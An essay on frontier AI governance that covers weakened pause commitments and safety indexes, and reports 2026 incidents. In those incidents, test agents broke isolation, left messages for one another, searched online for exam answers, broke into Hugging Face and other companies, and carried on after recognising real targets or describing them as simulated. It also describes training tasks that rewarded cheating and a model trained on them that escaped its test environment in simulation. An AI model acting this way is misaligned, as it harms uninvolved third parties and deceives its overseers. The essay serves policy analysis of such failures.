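Four grades fell and one rose, but some of these changes mean little. A C+ begins at 2.3, so OpenAI lost its C+ by 0.02 points, and the index still lists its grade as a C+ in one place. The institute also added a reviewer and two indicators, on safety incidents and military work. Either change could lower a company's grade even if its behavior had not worsened. xAI's fall is harder to dismiss, because reviewers found no evidence of a meaningful safety team there and no procedure connecting the company's danger thresholds to its decisions about releasing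 models.

A more basic problem is that the index mostly measures things other than whether companies keep their promises. Reviewers grade against absolute standards, so a company could keep every promise and still get a D. The indicators include scores on safety benchmarks and whether a company answered the institute's own survey. They also include whether it endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) until scientists broadly agree that it is safe, although declining to endorse a ban does not break a promise.

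The index also comes from an advocacy organisation. The Future of Life Institute says it chose reviewers for their expertise and lack of conflicts of interest, let them decide how much each indicator should count, and published the evidence they used. But the institute picked both the reviewers and the questions, and one of the seven reviewers leads a group that campaigns for AI regulation. Individual grades are confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether one severe reviewer pulled an average down. Readers who share the reviewers' standards can still learn a lot from the grades, but the grades are opinions about how good companies' practices are and don't establish that anyone broke a promise.

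The evidence behind the grades is more useful, and it includes a fairly plain case of companies breaking a promise. The French developer Mistral signed the Seoul commitments in May 2024 and so promised to publish a safety framework, but it had not published one by June 2026. Neither had the Chinese company Z.ai, which signed under its earlier name, Zhipu. They were probably not the only ones. Twenty companies made the Seoul promise, and METR's comparison covered only the twelve frameworks that companies had published by December 2025. If METR missed none, at least eight signatories had still not kept the promise after 19 months, even if some had written frameworks they did not publish.

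The index adds less on the security of model weights, the weakest area in the White House study. The institute says it could not assess companies' investment in protecting weights because they rarely disclose it. It also could not verify what companies reported about themselves. Outsiders still could not check the promise to protect weights a year and a half after the earlier study's cut-off.

### What happened to the promise to pause

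The most expensive promise in any safety framework is to stop. If a company's models become dangerous faster than its safeguards improve, keeping this promise could cost it its place in the market. Anthropic made the promise most prominently. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a response to the British government, it described the pause as perhaps the "most notable aspect" of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The wording has since changed considerably:

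- **September 2023.** In the first version, Anthropic (2023) committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to build them outran its ability to follow its own safety rules. It promised to plan its finances so that it could afford to stop. It also refused to count other companies' dangerous models as part of the normal background risk, because that would invite a race to the bottom. The policy allowed a substantial loosening only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent.
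- **October 2024.** The second version widened the exception, as Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. If another developer was about to pass one of the danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own. It would then press the US government to act.
- **May 2025.** The summary of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still called it "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophe without adequate safeguards.
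- **February 2026.** Version 3.0 dropped the pledge and separated Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. The July update, version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), says that the company "cannot commit to following them unilaterally", meaning the recommendations.

Anthropic's current policy requires it to delay in two situations. Both involve a "highly capable" model, roughly one that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost or double the pace of AI progress. If Anthropic has such a model and is clearly ahead of everyone else, it must delay as needed until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If every competitor with such a model has strong safeguards, Anthropic must delay until its own safeguards match theirs.

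Neither situation covers a close race in which one rival is careless, which is probably what most people fear. In such a race, the policy doesn't require Anthropic to delay, though the company says it would "strongly consider" doing so. In April, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks fit, but it would surely have that freedom without a policy.

The index's reviewers describe a similar retreat at three other companies. OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, allowed it to release a model only if the risk after safeguards was "medium" or lower, and to develop a model further only if that risk was "high" or lower. The 2025 version allows OpenAI to relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. To do so, OpenAI must judge that the change does not meaningfully add to the overall risk, announce the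 change publicly, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's. These conditions make the exception narrower than the reviewers' summary suggests, although OpenAI decides whether it has met them.

The claim that Google DeepMind and Meta weakened their commitments to pause development rests on the reviewers' reading of the companies' documents. The reviewers concluded that Google DeepMind had effectively voided the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework. Meta's 2025 framework included the words "we will stop development," which METR quoted, but a reviewer judged that Meta's new framework, issued in April 2026, had also retreated from pausing.

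The companies have not entirely given up the idea of pausing. In June 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both said that the world should be able to slow or halt work on frontier models if necessary, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has also spoken in favour of a pause. No company has offered to stop first. According to the index, each of these calls depends on well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, all stopping at once on terms that everyone can verify.

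### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic explained its decision in much more detail than the other companies did. Its main argument is that a pause by one company could leave the world less safe, because total risk depends on what all developers do. If careful developers stop while careless ones continue, Anthropic argues, the careless ones will determine how fast the technology advances. The careful ones will also lose their place at the frontier and, with it, their ability to do useful safety research there.

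In its announcement of version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) said that under the old policy it had expected tests to show dangerous capabilities clearly, so that crossing a threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act. In biology this did not happen. Its models passed most of the quick tests, so Anthropic could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests were too crude to show that the risk was high. The company supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were also ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies end.

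Governments had moved slowly, and some of the safeguards that Anthropic had envisaged for later models might be impossible for one company to build. Anthropic cited a report in which RAND, a research organisation, says that defending model weights against top-priority operations by the most capable states is "currently not possible". Anthropic could have technically kept its promise by defining the future safeguards so that they were easy to meet. It said that this would have undermined the spirit of the policy, and changed the promise openly instead.

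The argument about collective action is serious, but any developer that thinks it is more responsible than its rivals can use it, and most developers probably think this of themselves. If they all reason this way, nobody pauses, and each can say truthfully that pausing alone would have achieved little. The index's reviewers made much the same complaint when they said that conditional promises encourage a collective race to the bottom.

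The argument also assumes that a pause would not change what others do. Williams and Freund, who write for the research centre GovAI, think a pause might have done so. A company that gave up revenue because it thought its own model too dangerous would have sent a credible signal that could have prompted governments to address the collective problem. A published report that calls the risk unacceptable and then justifies releasing the model anyway is unlikely to have the same effect.

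Even so, they came to view the new policy more favourably. They had already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause. The old policy also gave the company a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, since admitting it would trigger expensive safeguards or a halt. The new policy lowers none of the existing safeguards and requires a Risk Report every three to six months, which must explain why the company decided to go ahead. Anthropic still does most of the assessment itself. The policy requires an outside review in only two cases. One is when a report covers a highly capable model and the public version omits so much that readers could not judge the conclusions. The other is when the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps to oversee the company, asks for a review.

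### Whether withdrawing a promise breaks it

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite of the policy, argued in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had always been able to revise it and had said it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. But he conceded that people could easily get the impression that Anthropic had made a binding promise to pause, and that Anthropic was responsible for this. A commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* said that Anthropic employees had called the policy binding more than a dozen times. This is one person's recollection, though it fits Karnofsky's concession.

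Suppose a crane operator promises to stop work when the wind reaches 40 miles an hour. At 35, he announces that he will now stop only if operators on neighbouring sites do too. He has never worked in a forbidden wind, so his record is perfect. But people who relied on the promise, perhaps by not asking the city for a rule about wind, have lost its protection just as it began to matter.

Anthropic's old safety policy required the company to make a documented case that it had reduced the risks of misalignment, in which a model pursues goals its makers did not intend, once a model could do the work of a junior researcher. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic said that its latest model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed that threshold, but that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult". Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy removed both the threshold and the requirement. To its credit,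 Anthropic had published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 even though the old policy did not yet require one.

The crane comparison is unfair to Anthropic in one respect. Stopping a crane makes its own site safer whatever the neighbours do, while Anthropic argues that stopping alone could make everyone less safe. If that is right, keeping the promise would have been a mistake. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz criticises the new policy for giving up on hard commitments, but he argued in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that breaking a commitment officially now shows more integrity than breaking it silently later. This seems correct, but it defends Anthropic's candour rather than the promise. Nobody has shown that Anthropic broke its pledge to pause while the pledge was in force. But the episode shows that such a pledge lasts only as long as the company thinks it wise, which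 makes it a poor foundation for anything that has to hold under commercial pressure.

### Cheap promises and costly ones

Smaller changes raise the same difficulty, because a company can reach full compliance by changing either its conduct or its promise. Anthropic reviewed its own compliance in October 2024 and admitted several lapses. It had finished one round of tests three days late. Some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities, and in one area the tests were not designed to establish the safety margin mentioned in the policy. Anthropic judged that the lapses posed minimal risk. It then extended the interval between tests from three months to six, saying the shorter interval had led to rushed work, and replaced the fixed margin with a looser requirement.

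In May 2025 the company excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats its next level of security had to withstand, and it activated that level the same month. It said the dangers in question were more likely to come from many users getting round a model's safeguards than from an employee stealing the weights. Each of these changes may well have been sensible, but anyone checking only whether a company met the policy in force on a given day would count all of them as compliance.

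Anthropic's record also contains the best evidence that promises can work. Its policy required stronger protection against chemical and biological misuse once models reached a certain level, and Anthropic built that protection, including classifiers, programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers. Anthropic says the policy pushed it to do so, and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months. A company is not a neutral judge of its own motives, and the cost was evidently bearable, since Anthropic calls it reasonable. Still, the promise was substantial, and Anthropic kept it when it came due.

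Of the four companies accused of retreating on pauses, three lead the index. A simple count of weakened promises would rank them below a company such as DeepSeek, which has no framework of its own to weaken. Specific public promises give critics something to check, and it would be wrong to conclude that these companies should have promised less. Anthropic's published review of its lapses also does not show that it has more of them than companies that publish no such review.

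Regulators could settle some of these questions, since the European AI Office, at least, can demand information that companies do not publish. So far, no official finding that a company breached SB 53 or the EU Code appears to be public. This is weak evidence of compliance, because authorities have had the power to enforce either one for less than a year. The index's reviewers warned that the new laws would matter only if authorities enforced them rigorously.

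Outside auditors may produce evidence sooner. Anthropic's current policy provides for a third party to review the company's compliance about once a year. But the review will cover procedures, and the policy expressly excludes "substantive outcomes" from the review's focus. A good result would confirm that the company had written and shared its reports as promised, but not that doing so had made its models safer.

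### The chemical industry's experience

The American chemical industry has a longer record of this kind of self-regulation. In 1984 a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and badly damaged the industry's reputation. Later that decade, the main American trade association adopted Responsible Care, a programme that committed its members to codes of practice on matters such as preventing pollution and preparing for emergencies. Like most of the AI promises, the programme had no explicit penalties for members that fell short.

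*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) compared the toxic emissions of programme members with those of other American chemical companies between 1987 and 1996, allowing for differences in size and type of business. Companies that joined tended to pollute more than their peers. After the programme began, members reduced their emissions more slowly, on average, than non-members. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is hard to sustain without explicit sanctions, because a company can benefit from the reputation of membership while leaving the effort to others.

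The study undermines the assumption that joining a programme and adopting its codes leads to better results. It does not prove that the programme made its members worse. Members may have had plants that were harder to clean up, or the programme may have led outsiders to improve too, which a comparison between the two groups would not show.

The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, averaged 74.4% in the White House study, while the other ten companies averaged 40.7%. This looks like the opposite of the chemical industry's result, but the two studies measured different things. Wang and colleagues looked for published evidence that companies had taken the promised steps, while King and Lenox looked at pollution. A chemical company that had adopted every code and written about it at length would have scored well on a test like Wang and colleagues', however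 much it polluted.

King and Lenox could examine what factories did, not just the codes, because American law already required factories to report their toxic releases, whether or not they belonged to Responsible Care. Frontier AI has no comparable public record. The incident reports that the new laws require may eventually supply part of one, but for now anyone repeating the study for AI has to start with what the companies choose to publish.

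## Whether the results have been tolerable so far

A published safety framework is an output, something that a policy makes people produce or do. Outcomes are what then happens, such as whether anyone is harmed. Whether companies keep their promises doesn't determine whether they cause a disaster, so Dror's condition needs evidence about outcomes too.

No technology this powerful will be without failures, so it seems fairer to ask whether the results have been tolerable. People tolerate a risk when they put up with it for a benefit and keep it under review, whereas an acceptable risk needs no further reduction. Tolerability is the lower standard, and defenders of present governance have a respectable case that the results meet it.

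### The case that things have gone well enough

No public evidence links a frontier model to a mass-casualty event. Since the White House commitments of July 2023, the public has learned of no harm from these models on the scale that American state laws treat as a catastrophe.

Anthropic also held back Mythos, a model that it considered too dangerous. In April 2026 it shared the model with only a small set of technology, financial and security organisations so that they could repair the flaws the model found, according to AEI, a Washington think tank. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026) relays a Bloomberg report that members of a private online forum gained unauthorised access on the day of the announcement and used Mythos regularly afterwards, though apparently not for hacking. Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment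 Consolidate AI Power* objects to the restriction itself, arguing that limiting access concentrates control in a few companies while the defences that society needs in the long run are underfunded.

Relations with government testers have mostly been good. The US government and Britain's AI Security Institute both helped test the safeguards of Anthropic's Fable 5 by attacking them before its release in June. The benefits of AI are also large enough to affect the judgement. Anthropic says it has hundreds of millions of users, and AI models' skill at finding software flaws, which alarms governments, also helps the people who fix them.

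In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that ordinary institutions should be able to cope with AI because it will transform society over decades, roughly as electricity did. Organisations adopt new tools slowly, especially where mistakes are dangerous, which gives courts, regulators and security teams time to respond. Companies also have commercial reasons for caution. Self-driving car makers with poor safety records, for example, have fared worse than Waymo, whose record is better.

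Narayanan and Kapoor would put most defences against misuse outside the model. An email filter can stop a fraudulent message whichever model wrote it, whereas the model often has no way to detect that the message is fraudulent. They therefore want governments to concentrate more on resilience, the ability to absorb harm and recover from it, than on keeping powerful AI in a few hands. They accept that AI can do harm but regard a catastrophic loss of control as speculative. If they are right, present frontier AI governance does not need to be very strong, because it adds only a little to many older protections.

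### Agents that got out of their tests

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. (An agent is a model that works on a task by taking actions on a computer.) According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal research model did most of the damage. OpenAI had given it a hacking test called ExploitGym and intended each agent to work alone, without internet access.

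The agents left one another messages in a shared software store, reached the internet and searched for answers to the exam. They had an incentive to look, since 198 of the exam's 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed were among those 198. They broke into Hugging Face, where they ran code on dozens of servers, took a limited amount of private data and obtained credentials for the company's messaging platform. Many agents already had the correct answer but carried on because they had misread how OpenAI marked the exam, and the break-in did not improve their scores.

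They also used an application on Modal, a cloud platform, as a base for later attacks. Modal's technology chief told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that a customer had left an entry point open to anyone on the internet and that the platform itself was not compromised.

OpenAI had several chances to catch this earlier. A team there saw message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May. On 5 July the company opened a security incident after the agents' traffic knocked out the software store, but the leaders handling it did not understand what the agents had been doing. They rebuilt the store, and testing resumed. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. Three days later, an alert at OpenAI prompted the investigation that traced the break-in to OpenAI's own agents. OpenAI had monitors that read its models' written reasoning, but had not run them on these tests. It later found that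 its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in.

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs, in which the company found that its models had entered the systems of three organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a mistake in an outside partner's set-up had left the connection open. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed anything. In a wider search in August, Anthropic found another incident, from January.

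| Model | What happened | How it responded to signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Opus 4.6 | Broke into third parties' systems after failing to abort its task | Anthropic had not yet studied this in depth |
| Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target, copied user data and deleted records | Recognised that the company was real and carried on |
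| Mythos 5 | Published a booby-trapped software package that 15 real systems ran, then entered a security company's database | Kept describing its surroundings as simulated |
| Internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and entered one company's application | Stopped |

In July Anthropic called these incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. By September it had changed its mind, concluding in a longer assessment that the models had been reckless and had read the evidence in a way that suited their task. When its researchers edited the Mythos 5 transcript to make the real internet more obvious, the model mostly continued, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. The research model may have stopped by luck, since it continued the attack in most reruns. Anthropic also admitted that its pre-release checks had given no warning of misbehaviour this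 severe.

AI agents took unauthorised actions in tests run by Britain's AI Security Institute, which had deliberately allowed internet access. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports a series of such actions online by Mythos 5, and OpenAI reported two by its flagship model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The institute had not told the agents clearly what they could do on the open internet, but it did at least find and report the problems itself.

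The damage was modest compared with ordinary cybercrime, and parts of the aftermath fit Narayanan and Kapoor's view fairly well. Hugging Face found the intruders itself, both developers published unusually candid accounts, and the class action against OpenAI relies on an existing computer-fraud law. OpenAI also paused some of its training, and in late August its largest planned run was still on hold. But Narayanan and Kapoor assume that organisations will try out risky systems where failure does little harm before trusting them with anything important. In these cases the trials themselves damaged companies that had not agreed to take part.

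### Deaths and lawsuits

Some of the alleged harm to users is much more serious. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025, sued OpenAI that August, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him. OpenAI denies responsibility for his death. By October 2026 the company faced more than a dozen private suits over alleged harms, according to Tech Policy Press.

Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and the attorneys general of eight other states did the same on 14 October. They allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not, and that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections".

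These are allegations, and causation will be hard to establish. Among hundreds of millions of users, some would have taken their own lives even without a chatbot, so the cases depend heavily on what particular conversations contained. Still, Dror required results to satisfy both policymakers and the social groups they depend on, and the state officials who brought these suits are not satisfied.

The suits also show how much the assessment depends on the standard used. More than a dozen separate deaths would fall far below the American threshold for a catastrophe, while the European rules treat even one death as a serious incident if the model caused it. Someone who looks only for catastrophes will find none, partly because the definition excludes the harm that people are suing over.

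### The restrictions of June 2026

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of one model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to selected partners for defensive security work. The next day, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for compulsory testing of frontier models by a qualified third party, as Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* recounts.

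Researchers at Amazon had meanwhile found a way round some of Fable's safeguards, and their report reached the government. At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received a Commerce Department letter barring it from giving any foreign national, including its own employees, access to either model without a licence. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the letter gave no details of the security concern. It had no reliable way to check users' nationality on the spot, so it switched off both models for everyone.

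On 26 June the Commerce Department let certain trusted partners use Mythos 5 again. The same day, OpenAI announced that GPT-5.6 would go only to a small group of partners at first. OpenAI had agreed to this limit at the government's request, though it objected in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) to such a process becoming "the long-term default". The department lifted its controls on both Anthropic models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. GPT-5.6 went on general release on 9 July. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company had made "many changes" after talks with the administration and called the government's technical capabilities "impressive", according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026).

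This could look like a system that works. One company found a weakness in another's model, the government heard about it, the developer repaired it and federal testers checked the repair, all within three weeks. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says a new filter blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but also blocks more harmless coding requests than before.

The legal basis of the Commerce Department's order makes this reading hard to defend. Ten days earlier, President Trump had signed an order that barred using his voluntary testing scheme to create a compulsory licence. The department then demanded a licence under a different law. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) called it novel both to treat a model itself as a controlled item and to treat remote access to one as an export. In three advisory opinions,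 the department itself had concluded that remote access to software was not an export, and a bill before Congress would grant the power that the department seemed to assume it already had. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada soon sued to overturn the department's order.

The government would hardly have needed such a stretch if it had been satisfied with its AI rules. AEI concluded that the department had "strong-armed Anthropic into changing its safety protocols, ending an era". Transformer's opinion piece *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* criticised the lack of rules on who may switch off a model and on what evidence. Even Anthropic wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases, but through a fair and transparent process set by statute.

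It is still disputed whether Fable was dangerous enough to justify any of this. Anthropic says that many weaker models could find the flaws that Amazon reported Fable finding, and that every model it tested could reproduce the one demonstration of an attack. Anthropic has an obvious interest in saying so. If it is right, the government took a leading model away from everyone over an ability that was already widely available, but if it is wrong, thousands of hours of testing before release, some of them by the government's own experts, missed something serious. Developers and officials also had no agreed way to measure how bad such a bypass was, and Anthropic began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft and Google only afterwards.

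So the episode looks much more like a government finding existing governance inadequate and improvising. This went tolerably well because Anthropic could turn its models off. Lawfare points out that policymakers may have no remedy once a developer releases an open model.

Another gap is that the government was reviewing the release of GPT-5.6 Sol while trouble was developing inside OpenAI's own tests. The model reached the public on 9 July, after weeks of government attention to what outsiders might do with it. On 8 July, OpenAI's agents, some of them running on GPT-5.6 Sol, had already rebuilt their message board, and within days they were inside Hugging Face's systems.

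### What three clean years can prove

No catastrophe has happened so far, but that does not show that the risk is low. If the chance of a catastrophe is p every year and each year is independent, the chance of getting through three years without one is (1 − p)³.

Someone who starts out thinking that annual risks of 1%, 10% and 20% are equally likely can use Bayes' rule to update after three clean years. They multiply each starting probability by the chance of three clean years at that level of risk, then rescale the results to add up to 100%.

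| Annual risk | Chance of three clean years | Weight before | Weight after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 97% | 33% | 44% |
| 10% | 73% | 33% | 33% |
| 20% | 51% | 33% | 23% |

The clean record only slightly favours the lower risks, reducing the person's average estimate of the annual risk from about 10.3% to 8.4%. At the usual 95% confidence level, three clean years rule out only annual risks above 63%. Ruling out a 10% annual risk would take 29 clean years, and ruling out 1% would take about 300.

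Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that anyone can put reliable probabilities on AI catastrophes. They may be right, but the argument from a clean record is still weak. The calculation shows that the record does little to distinguish between the possible levels of risk, and it doesn't require knowing which level is correct.

A constant risk is also a generous assumption. The models of 2023 could do far less than those of 2026, so the early years are weak evidence about the present risk. Models with Mythos's hacking ability had existed publicly for about eight months by December 2026, and even if the annual risk of a disaster were 20%, eight months would pass without one 86% of the time. For a disaster that would leave no survivors, a clean record is no evidence at all, since anyone alive to check the record would find it clean whatever the risk had been.

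Experts do rely on the absence of major incidents as evidence. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, it agreed that the risk of a catastrophe was "very low but not negligible", and added that it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. That was sensible given what METR knew in March. But in January, an early version of the same model had broken into outside systems during a test, and nobody discovered this until August. The incident does not refute METR's reasoning, which was about public use, but it does mean that the record was worse than it appeared.

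METR (2026) was more critical of a separate argument in Anthropic's February risk report, about AI that automates research. It did not think the report adequately supported its claim that the catastrophic risk from such AI was very low.

Near misses help us estimate the risk of catastrophe because they are more common than catastrophes. The annual risk depends roughly on how many near misses occur and how likely each one is to become a catastrophe. With five near misses a year, a 1 in 500 chance each time gives an annual risk of about 1%, while a 1 in 50 chance gives about 10%. The incidents of 2026 provide some evidence about how often near misses occur, but much less about how likely each one is to become a catastrophe, and people will now disagree about that likelihood.

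Some of the evidence about the odds is encouraging. The agents ran without the protections that ordinary users get. OpenAI found that its models' tendency to attack infrastructure in this exam could fall more than a hundredfold with the set-up and instructions used in ChatGPT, and Anthropic says that Fable 5's filters would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth. But no barrier at OpenAI confined the agents to minor damage at Hugging Face. The harm was limited largely because they were looking only for exam answers.

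Even the number of incidents is uncertain. Anthropic's first search found six bad runs among 141,006, about one in 23,500, and missed the January case. A second search covered roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else of similar severity. A developer that has never searched its records would report no near misses and look safer than Anthropic.

### Credit and blame

Even if the results have been tolerable, present frontier AI governance may have contributed little to them. Perhaps the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, or few people with access to them wanted one, or existing criminal law and computer security prevented most of the harm. No law required Anthropic's restraint with Mythos, for example. ARI, an American advocacy group, called that restraint commendable but warned policymakers not to assume that other developers would follow the precedent.

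Anthropic suspects that it prevented worse incidents by cleaning up its training tasks. In April 2026 it froze changes to the tasks for about a month and found problems with more than 10% of them, including tasks that rewarded cheating. To see what might have happened without the clean-up, its researchers deliberately trained a model on 80 tasks that were open to cheating. In simulations, that model was willing to break out of its test environment and attack other systems. Anthropic reports that none of the ordinary models it tested misbehaved to the same degree.

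This is better evidence than most, since it compares what happened with roughly what would have happened without the precaution. But the precaution was an engineering decision, and Anthropic doesn't attribute it to any law or promise in its account, so the comparison does little to show that the rules work.

It is just as hard to blame the present rules. The agents' break-ins do not prove that these rules are worse than the alternatives, because a stricter law on releasing models might not have applied to a private test. The way the incidents came to light is more revealing. Hugging Face, the victim, went public first. OpenAI then connected its own alert to that disclosure, and Anthropic began searching because of OpenAI. If Hugging Face had missed the intrusion, as two of the organisations in Anthropic's cases missed theirs, the sequence might have started later or not at all.

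Researchers would normally study this problem by comparing places with and without a policy. King and Lenox, for example, could compare chemical companies inside and outside Responsible Care. Researchers can't make such a clean comparison for frontier AI, because developers sell much the same models in California, where SB 53 applies, and in states with no frontier AI law. If California's law makes a model safer, Texans benefit too, so comparing the two states would not show the law's effect.

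The argument for building on present governance because it has worked is weaker if the good results come mainly from luck, or from habits that a company could drop next year. In that case the rules did not produce the results, so the results give little reason to think that a slight change to the rules is enough.

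## Who decides what counts as tolerable

Dror's first condition requires the results of present policy to be satisfactory, and a parenthesis lists the people they must satisfy. Two versions of that list are in circulation, and present frontier AI policy could meet the condition under one but not the other.

### Two versions of Dror's parenthesis

In the Spanish translation in Aguilar Villanueva's (1992) policy-making anthology, *La hechura de las políticas*, results must satisfy the policymakers and the social strata that the measure affects. English-language writers usually quote the condition as requiring that results satisfy the policymakers and the social strata on which those policymakers depend.

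Dror wrote the article in English, so the wording about dependence is probably the better guide to what he meant. It also fits his example of segregation. He claimed that changing values made the results of segregation unacceptable. The people it harmed had presumably never been satisfied with those results, so his claim makes most sense if he was thinking of groups with political power.

The condition is mainly about whether a policy can last if the groups that count are those policymakers depend on, since a government can move slowly while its important supporters are content. If the groups that count are instead those the policy affects, the condition is about whether the policy deserves to last.

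The Commerce Department's order of June 2026, for example, barred every foreign national from using two Anthropic models without a licence. A Canadian engineer who lost access was affected, but the US government does not depend on her for votes or much else. Her dissatisfaction counts against American policy if the policy must be tolerable to everyone it affects, but hardly matters if it need only be tolerable to the people the government depends on.

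The US government depends on AI developers because its testers need their permission to see a model before release. If the parties it depends on decide what is tolerable, governance was easy to call satisfactory for the first two years or so, because the companies had written many of the promises themselves and the government had accepted them. That verdict is harder to defend now that the heads of several of these companies want AI development to slow down.

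The other reading seems fairer, but no policy could fully satisfy it, because frontier AI affects nearly everybody and somebody will always be unhappy with the results. Anyone who prefers this reading needs a rule for deciding how much dissatisfaction is too much and when one person's benefit can justify another person's risk.

### Agreement as a test

Dror objected to Lindblom's test of agreement on the grounds that people can share the same ignorance. He argued that agreement is informative in a stable field, where people's estimates of a policy's effects roughly match its likely effects, but that in an unfamiliar field they may all be wrong for the same reason.

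How far a unanimous verdict can be trusted depends on how reliable and independent the judges are, as a calculation in the spirit of Condorcet, the eighteenth-century mathematician who studied juries, shows. Suppose that a policy is as likely to be safe as dangerous, and that five officials judge it independently. If each is right 70% of the time, a unanimous verdict is right almost 99% of the time. If misleading circumstances make each right only 40% of the time, a unanimous verdict is right about 12% of the time. If a sixth official then agreed, the verdict would look stronger but be even less reliable. Officials who all rely on the same company's test results are not independent, so their five verdicts may provide little more evidence than one.

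Dror also reversed Lindblom's observation that people can agree on a policy while disagreeing about its purpose. He thought that when conditions change quickly, people can usually agree more easily on the purpose than on the policy. For example, everyone can support raising the standard of living, but nobody has the experience that would help them agree on how to do it.

The Seoul commitments, which let each company set its own thresholds, fit this description fairly well. The signatories agreed that some risks are too high, which hardly anyone disputes, but left open what level is too high.

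Dror's own model also relies on agreement, but at a later stage. His test of the best policy is that analysts agree on it after a full and frank discussion of the values, alternatives and likely results. This is an improvement, because the analysts have to examine the consequences before they agree. But analysts can share a blind spot as easily as officials can, and somebody has to choose and pay them. Dror (1970), in *Policy Sciences*, later proposed more policy research organisations, some working directly for the public rather than for government.

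### Who takes part in the bargaining

Defenders of incrementalism do not usually claim that any agreement will do. On a standard account, small steps give defensible results only if:

- all or most social interests are represented;
- political resources are balanced enough that no single group or coalition dominates;
- political parties are moderate and pragmatic enough to converge on the centre.

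The political scientist Michael Hayes is among the defenders who take the problem of unequal power seriously. In *The Limits of Policy Change*, he combines incrementalism with the rule of law and wants a more balanced struggle among social interests. He is less troubled by partisanship, and argues in a later book, *Incrementalism and Policymaking in the USA*, that polarised parties can still compete by offering different small changes.

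Outside groups have been least represented in the federal testing framework. Constantin reported in August 2026 that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. In September, outside groups were still asking to see the finished document. The process was more open in Europe and the American states, where academics and civil society groups took part.

Developers have less of an advantage over the government than their critics sometimes suggest. The government needs their cooperation, but it showed in June that it could take a leading model off the market with one letter. Outsiders have much less influence. Hugging Face, for example, had no say in how OpenAI ran the tests that led to the break-in.

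Lindblom gave a good reply to complaints of this kind in his 1979 article, also in Aguilar Villanueva's anthology. He accepted that bargaining represents people very unequally, but he thought this was a reason to prefer central decisions only if they would represent people better. He also pointed out that strong central authorities have often protected inherited inequalities. The June order supports his view, since the department acted alone and left an affected customer to challenge the result in court.

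He limited his own defence by conceding that competition hardly touches the fundamental questions, which he said include the prerogatives of business. He blamed this on people having learned to hold much the same opinions about them. Whether a company may decide for itself how much risk to impose on strangers seems to be another such question, and even California's SB 53 leaves that decision with the companies.

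### How a safety regulator defines "tolerable"

In British safety regulation, "tolerable" has a fairly exact meaning. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates safety at work, developed the idea for nuclear power stations and then extended it. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, written for sites with major accident hazards such as chemical plants, divides risk into three regions. The limits between them come from a framework that HSE published in 2001:

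| Region | One person's annual risk of death | What the operator must do |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Above 1 in 1,000 for a worker, or 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public | Reduce the risk or stop, except in extraordinary circumstances |
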